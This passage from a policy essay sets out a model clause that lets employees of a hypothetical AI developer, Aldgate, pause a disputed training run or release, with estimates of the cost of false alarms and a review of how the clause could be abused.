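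Reports take little time to check. If each takes half a day to read, Aldgate uses about 33 days of staff time and has a chance to catch 16 grave decisions. Blocking releases is more disruptive. If one employee could stop any release for 30 days, her 49 false alarms would cause 1,470 days of delay. If an alarm instead paused the release for three days while the independent reviewer looked at it, and only a confirmed alarm added another 30, false alarms would cause 294 days of delay, including the delay from those the reviewer wrongly confirmed.

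But the reviewer wrongly dismisses about three of the employee's correct alarms, so Aldgate misses roughly one more grave decision for every year of delay it avoids. If a grave decision means dozens of deaths, that's a terrible trade. Aldgate would do better to tell the reviewer to confirm an alarm unless she finds a good reason to dismiss it. In the last row of the table, she confirms 95 per cent of the correct alarms and 30 per cent of the false ones. Only half of the blocks are then justified, but Aldgate misses about one more grave decision than it would with the employee alone, and false alarms cause 588 days of delay instead of 1,470.

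Delay can also lead to deaths if, for example, the model would have helped doctors. Nobody knows how many disputed decisions at real AI developers are grave. If the number were 100 in 1,000, about 64 per cent of the employee's alarms would be right, and she would have a much stronger case for a longer block.

### A model clause

Aldgate could use the following clause in its approval rules. The clause makes the pause a built-in exception, so an employee who keeps to its terms isn't overriding anything.

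1. Trigger: A person may call for a pause if she reasonably believes that a planned training run, internal use or release would cause death, serious injury or comparable harm, or that someone misled its approvers about an important fact.
2. Who may invoke it: Any employee, contractor or auditor who works on the model may call for a pause, and one person is enough.
3. Evidence: She writes a page setting out the facts, the records that support them and the best evidence against her view. Second-hand information is enough for a report, but a pause requires at least one record that a reviewer can examine.
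4. Scope: The pause covers only the disputed decision. It doesn't allow anyone to remove a safeguard, hold up a security fix, destroy data or send confidential information outside the company.
5. Time limit: The team responsible must stop when it receives her page. The pause lasts three days, and the reviewer may extend it once, by up to 30 days.
6. Review: A reviewer whom the board's safety committee has appointed in advance extends the pause unless she finds good reason to dismiss the concern. The authorised approvers then decide again in writing, with her report in front of them.
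7. Protection: The company may not punish anyone for using the clause honestly, even if she was wrong. For a year afterwards, a director outside her management chain must approve any dismissal, demotion or poor appraisal, with written reasons. Nothing in the clause limits her right to report to a public authority.

The deception part of the trigger is deliberately easier to meet than the systematic deception test. One serious lie is enough for a three-day pause, because the approval stays in place during the pause and the approvers soon get the decision back.

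### How people could abuse it

An employee who opposes all advanced AI could describe every release as deadly, so the reviewer should dismiss any objection that would apply equally to every model the company makes. The approvers can avoid the trigger by asking no questions, because then nobody has to mislead them. Aldgate can make this harder by requiring approvers to record what they asked before they signed.

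Because one person can start a pause, five friends could take turns and delay a launch for fifteen days. A second pause on the same decision should therefore require new evidence. Managers could try to prevent pauses by moving likely objectors to other projects, so people should keep the right to start one for some months after they stop working on a model.

The evidence rule gives both sides a reason to manipulate the records. An employee might present only the worst forty runs out of thousands, and a manager might restrict access to the logs so that nobody can produce the record the clause requires. The reviewer should get the complete logs directly from the system that made them.

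Executives could avoid the clause by calling a release a security fix, so the head of security should have to certify that the fix is urgent, and the reviewer should check that claim afterwards. The clause's narrow scope seems right for a first pause, even though a company that deceived its safety group once may have done so elsewhere, because a company that has to stop everything will be tempted to find that nothing is wrong. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses the similar choice of whether a company that has broken its own framework should delay its plans until it complies in key areas or in every area. Even the most comprehensive approach in the paper requires a delay only until the company complies in key areas.

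People can exploit a deadline by stalling. If managers hand over the logs on the third day, the reviewer has no time to read them, so days spent waiting for records shouldn't count toward the deadline. An employee could also stall by holding her evidence until the night before a launch, when a pause would do the most harm. If she waited without a good reason, she should lose the right to a pause but keep the right to report.

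The review is probably the easiest part to corrupt, because a committee can quietly appoint reviewers who dislike making trouble. Aldgate should publish how many alarms its reviewers dismissed each year and how many of those later proved correct. Outside reviewers would be more independent, but they could leak sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, tracking which files they open and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room. They also warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, so the reviewer should be able to talk to them without their managers present.

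An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might invoke the clause to protect herself, a danger that Stubben and Welch also mention for hotlines. The director can approve her dismissal if her manager documented the poor work before she objected. The company can evade the clause by leaving an objector's title and salary alone but no longer inviting her to meetings, which is close to what the NRC's staff complained about. She should be able to complain to the same director, who would compare her work with that of colleagues who never objected.

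Under this clause, Aldgate's engineer could have paused Tern as soon as she had the launch manager's email, and would have had no reason to touch anyone's credentials. The reviewer could then have had the forty runs repeated on repaired software, which might have taken a week.
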